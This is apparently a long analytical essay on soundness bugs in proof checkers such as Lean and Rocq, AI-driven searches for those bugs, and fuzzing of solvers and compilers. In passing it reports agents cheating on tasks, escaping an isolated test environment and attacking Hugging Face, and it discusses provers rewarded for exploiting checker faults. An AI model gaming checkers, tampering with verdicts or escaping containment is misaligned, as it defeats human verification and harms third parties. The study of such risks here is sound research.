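Lean uses GMP, a widely used library, for arithmetic on large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean give incorrect results in corner cases. Lean's official portable releases for Linux used version 6.1.2, which came from an old collection of packages chosen so that Lean would run on many systems. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or newer. An independent checker with a different arithmetic library would catch a wrong result from GMP, unless its own library had the same bug.

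The limit of 128 megabytes per number also helps here. According to the release notes, it is partly meant to keep arithmetic within the range where the big-number library is "well exercised". Lean's developers closed off a region that past use had hardly tested, so its b_i no longer matters. This took less work than testing the region, and anyone who needs larger numbers can raise the limit.

### Questions in an unnatural order

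The kernel's equality test isn't always transitive, so it can accept A = B and B = C but fail to accept A = C. This alone doesn't make the kernel unsound.

To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had already found equal. After it had confirmed A = B and B = C, all three terms were in one group, so it could then accept A = C. The result of a check therefore depended on which checks had come before it. A and C are equal in Lean's theory, so even this dependence seems harmless.

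For each new inductive type, the kernel works out the recursor's type in one pass and its computation rules in another. Both passes must identify which constructor arguments are recursive, because each of those needs an induction hypothesis. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* declares a type in which this depends on a comparison like A = C, and the kernel found the two sides equal in only one of the passes. The recursor's type then included an induction hypothesis that its rule omitted, so the next argument ended up in the wrong position, which made `False` provable.

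The test needs both an unusual order of queries and constants chosen so that two terms' hashes match in one pass but not in the other, because the kernel checked its groups only when the hashes matched. In the types that people declare, a recursive argument is usually obvious, so the kernel can recognize it without a borderline comparison. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* instead uses the same defect to make the kernel give inconsistent results about whether a structure is a proposition.

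Replaying the declarations through an affected kernel didn't help, because it derived the same broken recursor again. Lean's developers replaced the groups with a plain record of each pair compared. The kernel now also type-checks the recursors it generates, which it previously added to the environment unchecked on the assumption that its code had built them correctly.

This fault is hard to place in a scheme that divides inputs into regions, because it depends on the whole sequence of comparisons. Each comparison might look familiar on its own, and a tester who tried them one at a time would get correct results. A count of features in Mathlib doesn't measure sequences.

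### Faults that people did reach

Ordinary source code has exposed faults in Lean before. On January 31, 2021, when Lean 4 was experimental, Himmel (2021) posted a one-line proof of `False` in *Contradiction?*. Lean defines n mod 0 as n, and its library includes a theorem proving this, but the kernel's built-in routine returned 0. The theorem gave 1 mod 0 = 1 and computation gave 1 mod 0 = 0, so 1 = 0 followed. De Moura pushed a fix within 11 hours.

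Himmel needed no metaprogram because library authors have to consider division by zero. They state and use a lemma for it, and eventually someone compares the lemma with the computed value. The elaborator can't block this comparison because both sides are well typed.

Lean's kernel could accept the result of running compiled code. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) applied this feature to a function that returns a random answer. Lean accepted a contradiction whenever the first run returned "false" and the second "true", about one time in four, and listed no axioms for the proof. The proof was ordinary human-written source, but writing it required thinking about how the kernel might fail.

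Ordinary users also run into faults outside the kernel, in compiled code. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reports that compiled code evaluated the largest 64-bit number as 1, while the kernel computed it correctly. Combining the two results proves `False`, but only with `native_decide`, the tactic that Mathlib bans. Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that works the same way. It uses a string operation whose logical definition in Lean and compiled version give different results for a slice at an enormous position. Lean lists an extra axiom for this proof, as a warning to the reader.

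The faults that people ran into through ordinary use were all cases where two ways of computing the same thing gave different answers. Users compute constantly, so they have many chances to notice such a difference, but this gives them no chance to notice a missing check on malformed declarations.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers keep a public list of serious bugs since version 8.0, and each entry has a space for the risk of meeting the bug by accident. As of version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md* has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. (The total includes some faults in libraries and in the separate checker coqchk.)

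| Part of Rocq | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Fast evaluation and equality testing | 19 |
| Universe levels | 7 |
| Basic typing rules, including termination checks | 6 |
| Conflicts with library axioms, including faulty floating-point rules | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Primitive projections | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Some notes on risk could also describe Lean's recent faults. Rocq's developers call several bugs unlikely to occur "by chance", often because they require a plugin, which is Rocq's nearest equivalent to a metaprogram. These notes are estimates about human inputs, and may be right about them but still be a poor guide to what a search program will do.

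Rocq's bugs fall into some of the same groups as Lean's. One of its fast evaluators confused constructors in types with more than 256 of them, a size that a person rarely needs but a program can easily generate. Another translated the names `α` and `__U03b1_` into the same name, which made it possible to equate `True` with `False`. A third used an optimization that failed for certain combinations of shared computations, and the list calls this bug "unrealistic to be exploited by chance".

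Other entries are much closer to everyday use. From version 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, multiplication of large integers was wrong on 32-bit machines, a bug listed as a critical risk. The virtual machine also had a memory fault on floating-point operations in version 8.13.0, which the developers fixed in the next patch release. Users tend to find such faults quickly in heavily used features.

Less obvious faults can last for years. In May 2006 the developers added template polymorphism, which lets one type definition serve at several universe levels. Four entries in the list trace back to that change, with fixes in 2011, 2014, August 2019 and November 2019. The last two faults remained for 13 years, even though people used the feature regularly and the chance of triggering them by accident is listed as "moderate".

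Rocq's biggest difference from Lean is its guard checker, which tests whether recursive functions terminate. If it accepted a function f with f(n) = f(n) + 1, then f(n) would equal its own successor, which is a contradiction. Rocq Prover (2025) lists a repair to the guard checker as a highlight of version 9.1.0, and at least three more faults have been found since.

One failure involves functions that call each other. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* explains that the checker examined each function's calls to itself but not its calls to the others. If no function called itself directly, the checker treated their parameters as unchanged, even when a parameter grew with every call. The resulting proof of `False` needs no plugins, axioms or unsafe settings.

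VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected by another, older fault. A recursive function could pass itself to a second recursive function, which then applied it to a value that wasn't smaller. The checker unfolds plain definitions, so it would have detected this if the second function had been one. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-72705* notes that purely definitional code is enough to trigger the fault. The remaining fault involves rewriting an argument along an equality between types, and it is still present in 9.2.0 according to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*.

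All of this is ordinary source, so the filter that hid Lean's July bug is missing here. Yet the older fault apparently survived for as long as Rocq has had a guard checker, probably because people nearly always want their functions to terminate. When a function does terminate, the checker gives the right result despite the fault, and nobody notices. Users can therefore miss a fault even when ordinary source can reach it.

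Modules have also caused bugs in Rocq, because its kernel must compare a module's contents with its stated interface and track universe levels in both. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a recent bug in how Rocq handles a user switching off universe checking inside a module. Rocq should restore the previous setting when the module ends, but it restored only the main copy of the setting and not a second one, so part of the system could continue without checking universes.

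### Isabelle and the HOL systems

Isabelle's best-known inconsistency involved definitions. Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later, differently for different types. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that a constant's definition could depend on a type that in turn depended on the constant, and that Isabelle's test for circular definitions didn't follow this loop through the type. On Isabelle's mailing list, Kubota insists that this was a flaw in the logical kernel and not a programming trick, and quotes Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's main developers, who wrote that the problem "endangers the very core of what we are doing".

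As with Rocq's guard checker, ordinary definitions were enough to trigger the failure. But a mathematician has no reason to define a constant in terms of itself so indirectly, and it took two specialists in the theory of definitions to find the loop.

The HOL systems have fewer recorded soundness bugs. Homeier (2007) recalled that Ray Toal had found the last soundness bug in HOL that turned up "in the wild". The rule that replaces type variables handled a theorem's assumptions incorrectly, so Toal could prove something like 1 = 2. In the same exchange, Konrad Slind mentioned a bug that a developer had found by reading the kernel's source closely while modifying it. Before that bug, Slind could remember none since about 1990 or 1991.

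HOL Light has had an unsound version as well. Its kernel has no termination checker, universe levels or support for nested types, so a search has fewer features to exploit. The rest is mostly substitution, variable handling and the rules for new definitions. These can still contain bugs even in a small kernel, and Makarius, a longtime Isabelle developer, told the same mailing list that no prover in this family had ever been completely correct.

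### Whether the fixes broke any proofs

Fixing one of these faults should have made any library proof that depended on it fail. No such failure has been reported for the eight Lean faults. The current official kernel accepts the whole Mathlib export, and according to the release notes, the new check on generated recursors rejects only declarations that were already malformed. Upgrading to 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 did break some user code, but according to the notes, most of that was due to changes in tactics, names and the elaborator. The kernel changes that might affect an honest user are the limits on number size and recursion depth, and a user can raise both.

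Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list exchange (Schmalz, 2012) that he had never seen a piece of work spoiled by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. The Lean fixes are consistent with this.

In 2014 Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on the Mathematical Components library and found that Rocq's compiled files could omit constraints on universe levels. According to the list, people could have exploited this by mistake, but it includes no report of a false theorem in the library. Rocq also shipped a library of sets whose axiom contradicted the guard checker's rules, and the developers admit that this library had been inconsistent from the start. They repaired it in 2014 by tightening the kernel's guard checker to suit the library.

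The fixes support the reply that these bugs do little harm to human-written mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about machine-written proofs. Mathlib's proofs still passed after the fixes because none of them depended on the bugs. A collection of proofs from an AI agent that writes metaprograms would need to be tested separately.

### Where people have looked

The kernel received so many fixes in 30 days because the search for faults had changed. Some of the faults were months or years old by then, so the kernel hadn't suddenly become worse in July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported five of the eight faults in the table, using the company's AI models.

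Rocq's list depends just as heavily on a few people. It credits Gaëtan Gilbert, alone or with others, in 13 of its 55 entries and Guillaume Melquiond in eight. All eight of Melquiond's concern fast evaluation or the arithmetic that goes with it, while most of Gilbert's concern universe levels, modules and related parts of the type checker. If Melquiond had worked on modules instead, a different feature might have topped the table of Rocq's bugs.

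Finding one bug also leads people to related ones. Several entries in Rocq's list came from somebody investigating an earlier bug report, and Lean's developers followed the July bug with extra checks on nested types and projections. The bugs cluster partly because some features are hard to implement and partly because people look harder where a bug has already been found. The record doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

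A feature missing from the table may be sound or may simply be unexplored. For example, none of the eight faults concerns the Lean kernel's built-in rules for quotients (types made by treating some members of another type as equal) or for text strings, but we can't interpret that without knowing how hard people and machines had searched there. If several independent searches kept finding the same faults, that would suggest that few faults of the kind those searches can find were left. However, most entries in Lean's list credit only one finder.

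## Experiments in which AI agents were told to break a checker

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had AI agents try to break proof checkers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for about 72 hours of compute. Stérin gave them separate roles, lists of past bugs and tips from experts. This was a directed search, in which the agents had no theorem to prove and succeeded when a checker accepted a proof of `False`.

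| Checker | Proofs of `False` |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

They also found some lesser bugs. The proof that got past lean4lean presumably used a fault of lean4lean's own, since the official kernel held.

The March experiment reused a set-up from a month earlier, when the same model was used to write genuine proofs. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (2026), Stérin lists the model as having proved 258 of the 260 Rocq lemmas behind the fourth busy beaver number, which is the most steps a four-state Turing machine can run before it halts. About 70 percent of the model's proofs were shorter than the originals. The model also proved in Lean that a program in Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions, never stops.

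The honest prover produced no contradictions and the saboteur produced ten, but the two runs shouldn't be read as a controlled comparison. The honest prover's 258 clean proofs only put an upper limit of about 1 in 86 on the failure rate. The lemmas were also true, so if the checker had wrongly accepted a proof of one, the result would have looked like a success.

### Seven in three days against one a year

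Before the experiment, people found about one soundness bug a year in Rocq. The agents found seven in 72 hours, roughly 850 times that rate. They were clearly fast, but the figure of 850 deserves little weight.

People spend very few hours in a year of Rocq use trying to prove `False`. If they spent 100 hours a year on it (an invented figure), they would have found one bug per 100 hours of trying, compared with one per ten hours for the agents, and the ratio would drop from 850 to about ten. The 72 hours also exclude the time experts put into the tips and the years of bug reports used to make the lists.

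The agents also had many years of accumulated faults to find. Two of Rocq's universe-level faults went unfixed for 13 years. A first thorough search can find many such old faults at once, so another 72 hours on the repaired system might yield far fewer.

Even the figure of one a year depends on what counts as a bug. Rocq's public list has 55 entries between version 8.0 (2004) and version 8.20 (2024). That is nearly three a year, though some of them concern libraries or the separate checker coqchk. Counting proofs of `False` would give another figure, because one fault can allow several proofs. In August 2026, according to The Lean Language Reference, an OpenAI agent built two distinct exploits from a single fault in Lean's cached equality tests.

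The experiment also does not show that Lean's kernel was sounder than Rocq's. The tips differed between the systems, and Rocq's long list of past bugs gave an attacker many more leads than Lean's few known bugs. An attacker could also target the termination checker in Rocq's kernel, which Lean's kernel doesn't have.

### What the clean result for Lean was worth

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this kind of search as a loop in which a proposer suggests candidates and a verifier tests each one, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. A single file can show that a kernel accepts a proof of `False`, but no finite list of failed attacks can show that it never does, because that is a claim about every possible file.

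They prove that a better proposer doesn't remove this difference. Every success the loop reports is correct. But if the general problem is undecidable, as it is for finding exploits in arbitrary programs, any loop with a computable budget stops without finding a success in infinitely many cases where one exists. A well-trained AI model finds more successes within a given budget by proposing candidates in a better order, but the loop's failure to find one still doesn't prove safety.

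The theorem covers programs in general, so it doesn't imply that Stérin's agents missed anything in Lean. A failed search can still be evidence that there is no fault, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if one existed. Suppose an assessor gave even odds that the official kernel had a fault the agents could find. If the search had a 50 percent chance of finding such a fault, its failure should lower the assessor's estimate from 50 to 33 percent. If the chance was only 10 percent, the estimate should drop to 47 percent.

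The agents missed the phantom-parameter fault behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It stayed in Lean 4 until version 4.32.2, so it was there while they were attacking the kernel. Version 4.28.0, four releases before the July patches, also accepts exploits of the universe-level fault and the cached equality tests.

In January 2026, Hanson posted the malformed-number "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the official kernel accepted, though this may not count as a kernel bug. It is the closest thing to a human baseline for the March experiment, but it is the work of one person over an unrecorded number of hours.

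### The summer searches of Lean

On July 22, Patrick Hulin's search with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced the summer's first fix, which concerned opaque declarations. The Lean Language Reference credits Hulin and the model but doesn't give the prompts, the hours spent or the number of failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Kumar's Collatz file followed three days later. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes a remark that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching a company, so the file wasn't the by-product of an honest attempt to settle the conjecture.

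Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura reported six fixes from this search in the postmortem of August 1. According to the Lean Language Reference, three were for soundness bugs, in the module system, universe levels and internal names, and a fourth was for a possible soundness issue concerning free variables. The fifth bug affected only declarations that users had marked as partial or unsafe, and the sixth had no bearing on soundness. Only the universe-level bug could get a false proof past Comparator, and nanoda caught all six.

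Selsam's next three reports, made with OpenAI's internal models, were more serious. They showed how to prove `False` through cached equality tests, stuck types and overflowing reference counts. Lean's developers released fixes on August 21, and three days later de Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt.

The text of the wager raises the possibility that OpenAI's systems found some of Lean's bugs while cheating for reward. But the Lean Language Reference credits "AI adversarial testing" with finding these three bugs, which suggests the search was deliberate.

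Together, these searches and Kumar's file account for eight definite soundness bugs. How alarming that is depends on the checks a reader runs.

| What a false proof has to get past | AI-assisted finds that allowed it |
|---|---|
| Lean's own check, in the same process as the submitted code | 8 |
| The official kernel, after export | At least 4 |
| The official kernel after export, and nanoda as it then stood | 2 |

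The two holes in the last row are the phantom parameters, which needed a separate fault in an outdated version of nanoda, and the stuck types. Eight holes could affect a reader who used only the first of these checks, but exporting the proof and running a current version of nanoda left only one.

Other people used AI to search different parts of Lean and found different faults, so where bugs are found depends partly on where people choose to look. Trail of Bits came across the string-slicing fault, which lies outside the kernel, while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

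### What changed between March and September

In March, Stérin's agents found no proof of `False` that Lean's official kernel would accept. By mid-September, the kernel's developers had fixed eight soundness bugs that people had found with AI. At least three of the eight were already in version 4.28.0, so their discovery reflects a change in the searches rather than new mistakes in the kernel.

Newer models are the obvious explanation, and the dates fit Breitner's hypothesis that models had just become strong enough to find such faults. De Moura wrote in October that AI agents are "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including its kernel. But the summer searchers also had different budgets, instructions and access to help, and nobody has published these in enough detail to compare them with Stérin's.

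They also had better leads. The Collatz file, public from July 25, showed that the kernel's code for nested inductive types could hide a missing check. The fixes from Selsam's search with the cybersecurity AI came after the fix for that file, and one of them, the ban on names containing `_nested`, concerns the same code. An agent that started after July 25 could look for faults close to a known one, but the March agents had to work out for themselves where to look.

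Besides fixing the bugs, Lean's developers added checks on generated recursors, projection names and the types of local variables. Arthur Adjedj is working through a plan to renovate the kernel and is also working on simpler kernels. If an agent fails to break Lean next year, these changes will make it hard to know whether the kernel has improved or the agent was worse than Selsam's. A fair comparison would run both agents on the same old version of the kernel.

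Testers could also use old versions to measure how well a search finds faults. They could take the repaired kernel, undo one fix at a time, and give each damaged copy to an agent without saying which fix is missing. If the agent found 12 of 20 such faults within its budget, a later failure to find any in an undamaged kernel would be some evidence that the kernel is sound. However, the fixes are public, so a model's training data may include them, just as the training data for Kumar's model may have included the report of nanoda's fault. New faults invented for the test would avoid this problem, but they would need to be as subtle as the real ones.

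### Separating effort from input

These searches differ from ordinary human use in two ways, either of which could account for the results. The agents spent their whole budget trying to break the checker, which people rarely do, and they could send it inputs that people rarely send. A mathematician who spent 72 hours attacking Lean through ordinary source might find nothing, because the elaborator would keep unusual inputs from reaching the checker, but the same mathematician might get results much like the agents' by spending those hours writing metaprograms.

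An experiment could separate effort from input by giving the same model the same budget, version and tips in four conditions.

| Instruction | Ordinary source only | Metaprogramming allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prove this statement (which is false) | Ordinary proof search | Ordinary search with wider access |
| Find a fault in the checker | Directed search through the elaborator | Directed search with direct access to the kernel |

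The statements in the upper row are false so that every acceptance counts as a failure. They shouldn't be obviously false, so the smallest counterexample might be enormous, for example. If the model notices that a statement is false, it may refuse, or it may start looking for a fault in the checker, as in the lower row.

The prediction for Lean is fairly specific. No ordinary source is known to trigger any of the eight faults found with AI assistance, so if finding faults depends on access to unusual inputs, the left column should stay nearly empty however long the agents run. If it keeps filling, but more slowly than the right column, effort can make up for restricted access. Recording the finds after one, ten and 72 hours would help distinguish these cases. The columns should differ less for Rocq, because ordinary recursive functions have already exposed faults in its guard checker.

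A small number of faults can be enough to show a difference. If an agent finds seven faults with metaprogramming and none without, the chance of a split that uneven in that direction is 1 in 128 when both conditions are equal. Seven against three would be much weaker evidence, since equal conditions would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 17 percent of the time. Both figures assume that each find is independent. If an agent tends to find one fault and then several related ones, the figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, so the experimenters should run many separate agents and count how many find at least one fault.

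Giving a human team the same task would make the comparison between agents and people less speculative. The team would need the same hours, tips and access to metaprogramming, and would have to work without AI. The organizers would also have to decide whether equal effort means equal time or equal cost. Even a small trial would be better than comparing 72 hours of work by agents with a year in which hardly anyone was attacking Rocq.

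Any such trial should also recheck the results where the agents cannot interfere. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but they also broke out of the environment, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents told to break Lean could tamper with the program that reports Lean's verdict. An experimenter can easily recheck a proof of `False` by copying the export file to a clean machine and running the kernel there.

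### What this says about ordinary provers

A proof of `False` from a directed search shows that the checker has a fault and that an AI agent can reach it, but not how often a prover would reach it by accident while trying to prove a theorem.

Ordinary search could matter even if it very rarely finds a fault, because there is so much more of it. Suppose a directed search finds a fault every ten hours, and an ordinary prover is 10,000 times less likely to hit one in an hour of work. The ordinary prover would then need about 100,000 hours on average, or a little over four days with a thousand copies running in parallel. If it were a billion times less likely, the same thousand copies would need more than a thousand years. The March and summer results give no reason to favor either ratio. The upper left cell of the proposed experiment would measure the ratio for provers that write ordinary source.

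Directed searches may also change what ordinary provers do. Lean's developers turn exploits into public tests, which will probably end up in the training data of future models. A model trained on a dozen ways to derive `False` could reproduce one instead of finding it by chance, and if its training rewards any accepted proof, it would be rewarded for doing so. Patched kernels reject these exploits, but training systems sometimes use unpatched ones. In April 2025 DeepSeek released a prover whose proofs it had checked with Lean 4.9.0, when Lean was already close to version 4.20.0. A company that used a similarly old version now would be training its model against a kernel with publicly documented faults and working exploits.

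## What generated tests showed about solvers, compilers and other checkers

AI agents have been attacking Lean and Rocq only since early 2026, so there is little experience of how kernels handle inputs that people didn't write. Researchers have tested compilers and logic solvers with generated inputs for years, and one study compared the faults found this way with faults that human users had reported.

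The usual method is fuzzing, in which one program tests another on huge numbers of inputs that it generates at random or by mutating real ones. Wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes, because nobody has worked out the right answers to millions of random inputs. Differential testing avoids this problem by giving each input to two programs that should agree and looking at the cases where they differ. A related method compares a single program's results on related inputs. For example, a tester can check a compiler by rewriting a C program in a way that shouldn't change its behavior, compiling both versions and seeing whether they behave alike. Differential testing fails when both programs share a fault, as Lean's official kernel and lean4lean did with phantom parameters.

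### A proof checker inside Linux

Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system if a built-in analyzer can establish that they are safe. The analyzer is crude and rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might write n bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − n more. The analyzer tracks the two numbers separately, so it calculates that the program could write 1,600 bytes and rejects it. BCF, a research system from 2025, lets the user supply the missing proof as a certificate, which normally comes from a solver called cvc5. A checker inside Linux, about 5,000 lines of C, verifies each step of the certificate. If the checker accepts an invalid certificate, Linux may load an unsafe program.

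In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) wrote a replacement for this checker, proved it sound in Lean, and found 13 bugs in the original in the process. One faulty rule simplifies comparisons such as y × a < x × a by removing the multiplication. This works for ordinary integers, but the checker handles fixed-width numbers, and in signed 8-bit arithmetic 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. The rule can therefore produce a false statement, and they used one to build a 13-step certificate that "refutes" any condition. When they tried forged certificates on Linux, it loaded the programs when it used the old checker and rejected the certificates when it used the new one.

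They also ran both checkers on about 64 million mutated certificates in four 30-minute sessions. The mutations started from about 1,700 existing certificates and replaced whole terms and proof steps as well as single bytes. The proved checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Fuzzing exposed seven of the 13 bugs in the old checker, including two that no other method found. Failed proofs or reading the code revealed the other six. Triggering one of these six requires a formula nested 65 levels deep, which random mutation is unlikely to build.

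Ordinary use did not reveal these problems. Cai and colleagues loaded 1,588 compiled files from real projects, which required 276,604 certificate checks, and the two checkers led to the same verdict on every file. Yet on the 361 files from BCF's evaluation, the old checker accepted 7.2 percent of proof steps without checking them. cvc5 is designed to produce valid proofs, so there were no invalid steps for the missing checks to reject.

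BCF's checker had not been used much before these bugs were found, since it was about a year old and Linux needs special patches to run it. But more use of the same kind would hardly have helped find them, because another million certificates from cvc5 would mostly have given the checker more true steps to accept.

### Solvers and hardware tools

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers, text strings or other data can be true, and many program-verification tools depend on one. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, tested two of the leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5. They had the language model GPT-4 read documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their tool then inserted these pieces into the skeletons of old formulas that had once triggered bugs. It produced about ten million formulas, of which 727, or one in 14,000, triggered a bug. (The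 skeletons came from known troublemakers, so the rate for random formulas may be quite different.)

After removing duplicates, they reported 45 bugs. The solvers' developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 by the time of the paper. Most were crashes. In six cases a solver correctly classified a formula as one that could be true but gave an example that didn't satisfy it, and in four a solver gave the wrong answer about whether a formula could be true.

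Both solvers are widely used, and three of the bugs had survived in Z3 for more than six years. Most of the others existed only in development versions, so hardly anyone had run the faulty code. One developer thanked the researchers for finding a bug "that I introduced in my last patch". The study is therefore stronger evidence that generated tests catch new faults quickly than it is that many faults survive long use. The three old bugs may also have been crashes rather than wrong answers.

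In 24 hours, each fuzzer in the comparison ran less than half the lines of either solver, partly because the default settings turn off many features. The older fuzzers never reached cvc5's code for reasoning about sets, so finding no bugs with one of them would have been no evidence about that code.

Donaldson (2026), in a personal account of moving from formal verification to fuzzing, describes tests of two other kinds of verification tool. One was Frama-C, which analyzes C programs. Researchers ran it on random programs from Csmith, a generator built to test C compilers, and found fifty bugs, which Frama-C's developers fixed. The tests also exposed bugs in Csmith, which had generated some programs with no well-defined meaning. Donaldson gives no figures for how much Frama-C had been used.

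The other tests involved commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers use to confirm that a hardware design does the same thing as a program. Companies trust these tools enough to approve designs based on their results. Donaldson's group built a fuzzer, Equifuzz, that generates complicated designs equivalent to trivial ones. When a checker failed to prove such a pair equivalent, its error report often contained the wrong value it had computed. The testers could then run the checker to see if it would prove that the design produced that wrong value, and it sometimes did. A kernel that miscalculated 7 × 8 would likewise reject the correct answer and accept a wrong one.

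Equifuzz found several bugs of both kinds in major products, and the vendors fixed them. Heavy professional use had not exposed them, although honest users presumably had no reason to ask for a proof of the wrong value.

### Testing with false proofs

Zero-knowledge systems give the clearest comparison between valid and invalid tests. They let someone run a program and publish a short cryptographic proof that the output is correct, so others needn't rerun it. The system translates the program into constraints, which are equations that a record of the run must satisfy. If the translation leaves out a constraint, every accurate record still passes, but a false one may pass too, much as an invalid proof may pass a kernel that is missing a check.

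Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026), in *Lie to Me*, looked for omitted constraints by constructing records that had to be false. Their tool runs a generated program on two inputs that give different outputs, then combines the input of one run with the output of the other. It also mixes the intermediate values, because the system would reject a cruder forgery for violating some unrelated constraint. In one case, a system called Noir constrained the coordinates of a point on a curve but not the flag that marks the point as infinite. Changing the flag was enough to make the program appear to return 123 instead of 42.

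The tool found 13 bugs, seven of them affecting soundness, in four systems. With the same testing budget, an earlier tool that used only valid runs exposed none of the soundness failures found with forged records, though it was still good at finding cases where a system rejected valid runs. This is direct experimental evidence that valid inputs, such as the proofs in Mathlib, are a poor test for missing checks.

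Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *ARGUZZ*, tested six zero-knowledge virtual machines by deliberately making the proving side misbehave. They found 11 bugs in three of the machines, including three that affected soundness. One of these let RISC Zero, which was in production and had been through security audits, accept a proof that the remainder of 7 divided by 5 is 0. The fault affected every instruction with three register operands, and the developers had to change 43 files to fix it. They paid a bounty of $50,000.

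The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime had also gone undetected despite heavy use. According to kirancodes.me, an AI agent found it by running 105 million tests with 16 fuzzers over about 19 hours. A 156-byte archive could trigger the overflow if its compressed size was falsely recorded as the largest possible 64-bit number. Valid archives don't contain that value, so opening them would not have exposed the bug.

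### Whether the faults affect code that people write

Many compiler developers doubt that the faults found by generated tests matter. The Shape of Code's *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020) describes generated source code as so different from human-written code that it runs parts of a compiler that human-written code seldom uses. That makes it good at exposing mistakes, but programmers may never encounter those mistakes.

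*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019; final version published as *Compiler fuzzing*) examined 45 bugs that developers had already fixed in Clang/LLVM, a widely used compiler for C and C++. Each bug could make the compiler silently produce wrong machine code. Fuzzers had found 27 of the bugs, users had reported 10, and a formal verification tool called Alive had found the other 8.

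For each bug, they compiled 309 software packages, totalling over 10 million lines of code, and looked for effects in three stages. First, they made the compiler log a warning whenever it reached the faulty code and the conditions for the fault seemed to hold. Next, they compiled each package with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix and compared the machine code. If the code differed, they ran the package's own tests on both compiled versions. The experiments took about five months of machine time.

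| How the bug came to light | Bugs | Bugs that changed any package | Package builds changed | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 27 | 12 | 6 percent | 1 |
| User reports | 10 | 2 | 2 percent | 1 |
| Formal verification | 8 | 2 | 7 percent | 0 |

Ten of the 12 fuzzer-found bugs that had any effect altered fewer than one function in 1,000. The one test failure among them was in zsh, a command-line program. A further trial on SQLite, a database program with very thorough tests, gave one more failure, but the compiler had garbled the test code, not SQLite itself. Manual inspection of some of the other changes showed that most made no difference to what the program did or would matter only in very unusual circumstances.

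This is good evidence that people can live with the faults that fuzzers find in a mature compiler. Surprisingly, the user-reported bugs did no more damage, although each had already affected someone's real program. Of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs, 12 changed a package, compared with two of the ten user-reported bugs. If both kinds were equally likely to change a package, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would appear about one time in six, so the study doesn't show that fuzzer-found bugs are worse. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that developers had already fixed the faults that common code triggers, leaving only rare cases for fuzzers and users to find. This agrees with Bishop's calculation that faults which survive long use are mostly those that the same users rarely trigger.

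The tests could have missed some damage. In a sample of the packages, the median test suite ran 47 percent of the program's statements, and Marcozzi and colleagues did not measure effects on security. Still, the pattern is similar to Lean's, where no proof in Mathlib is known to have depended on the faults that Lean's developers fixed in 2026. Donaldson, who worked on the compiler study, also works on testing verification tools but has doubts about how dangerous those tools' bugs are.

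### Sources that keep whatever passes

One of the 45 bugs shows that a compiler bug with little effect on ordinary code can still be exploited. The compiler ran the faulty code for bug 15940, which a fuzzer had found, while compiling 158 of the packages, but the bug changed the machine code of none of them, so it was harmless by the study's measure. Marcozzi and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bauer and others, who had used the same bug to build a demonstration backdoor, a hidden way into a program. How often ordinary code triggered the bug didn't matter to them because they could write code that triggered it every time.

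A fault that hardly matters to human users can therefore matter greatly when inputs come from a source that keeps trying new ones and keeps whatever the checker accepts. The source doesn't need to be malicious. It could be a prover trained with a reward for each accepted proof.

Programmers usually move their code away from a compiler's faults over time, because when a fault breaks a program, the programmer notices the problem and changes the code until it works. Rewarding a prover for acceptance has the opposite effect, moving its output toward the checker's faults. Marcozzi and colleagues worried that programmers' workarounds might have hidden some bugs from their study, though they thought this had affected few packages.

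The Linux checker also shows that machine authorship alone doesn't cause trouble. Its everyday certificates all came from a program, and the gaps in its rules did no harm because cvc5 was designed to produce valid proofs and followed its own rules for doing so. The classical solvers that send certificates to Lean are in a similar position. An AI prover is riskier if nothing except the checker's verdict separates its good proofs from its bad ones. The fuzzing results don't measure how much riskier, because they count faults and disagreements, not how often an honest attempt to prove a hard statement ends in an exploit.

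### Where the comparison breaks down

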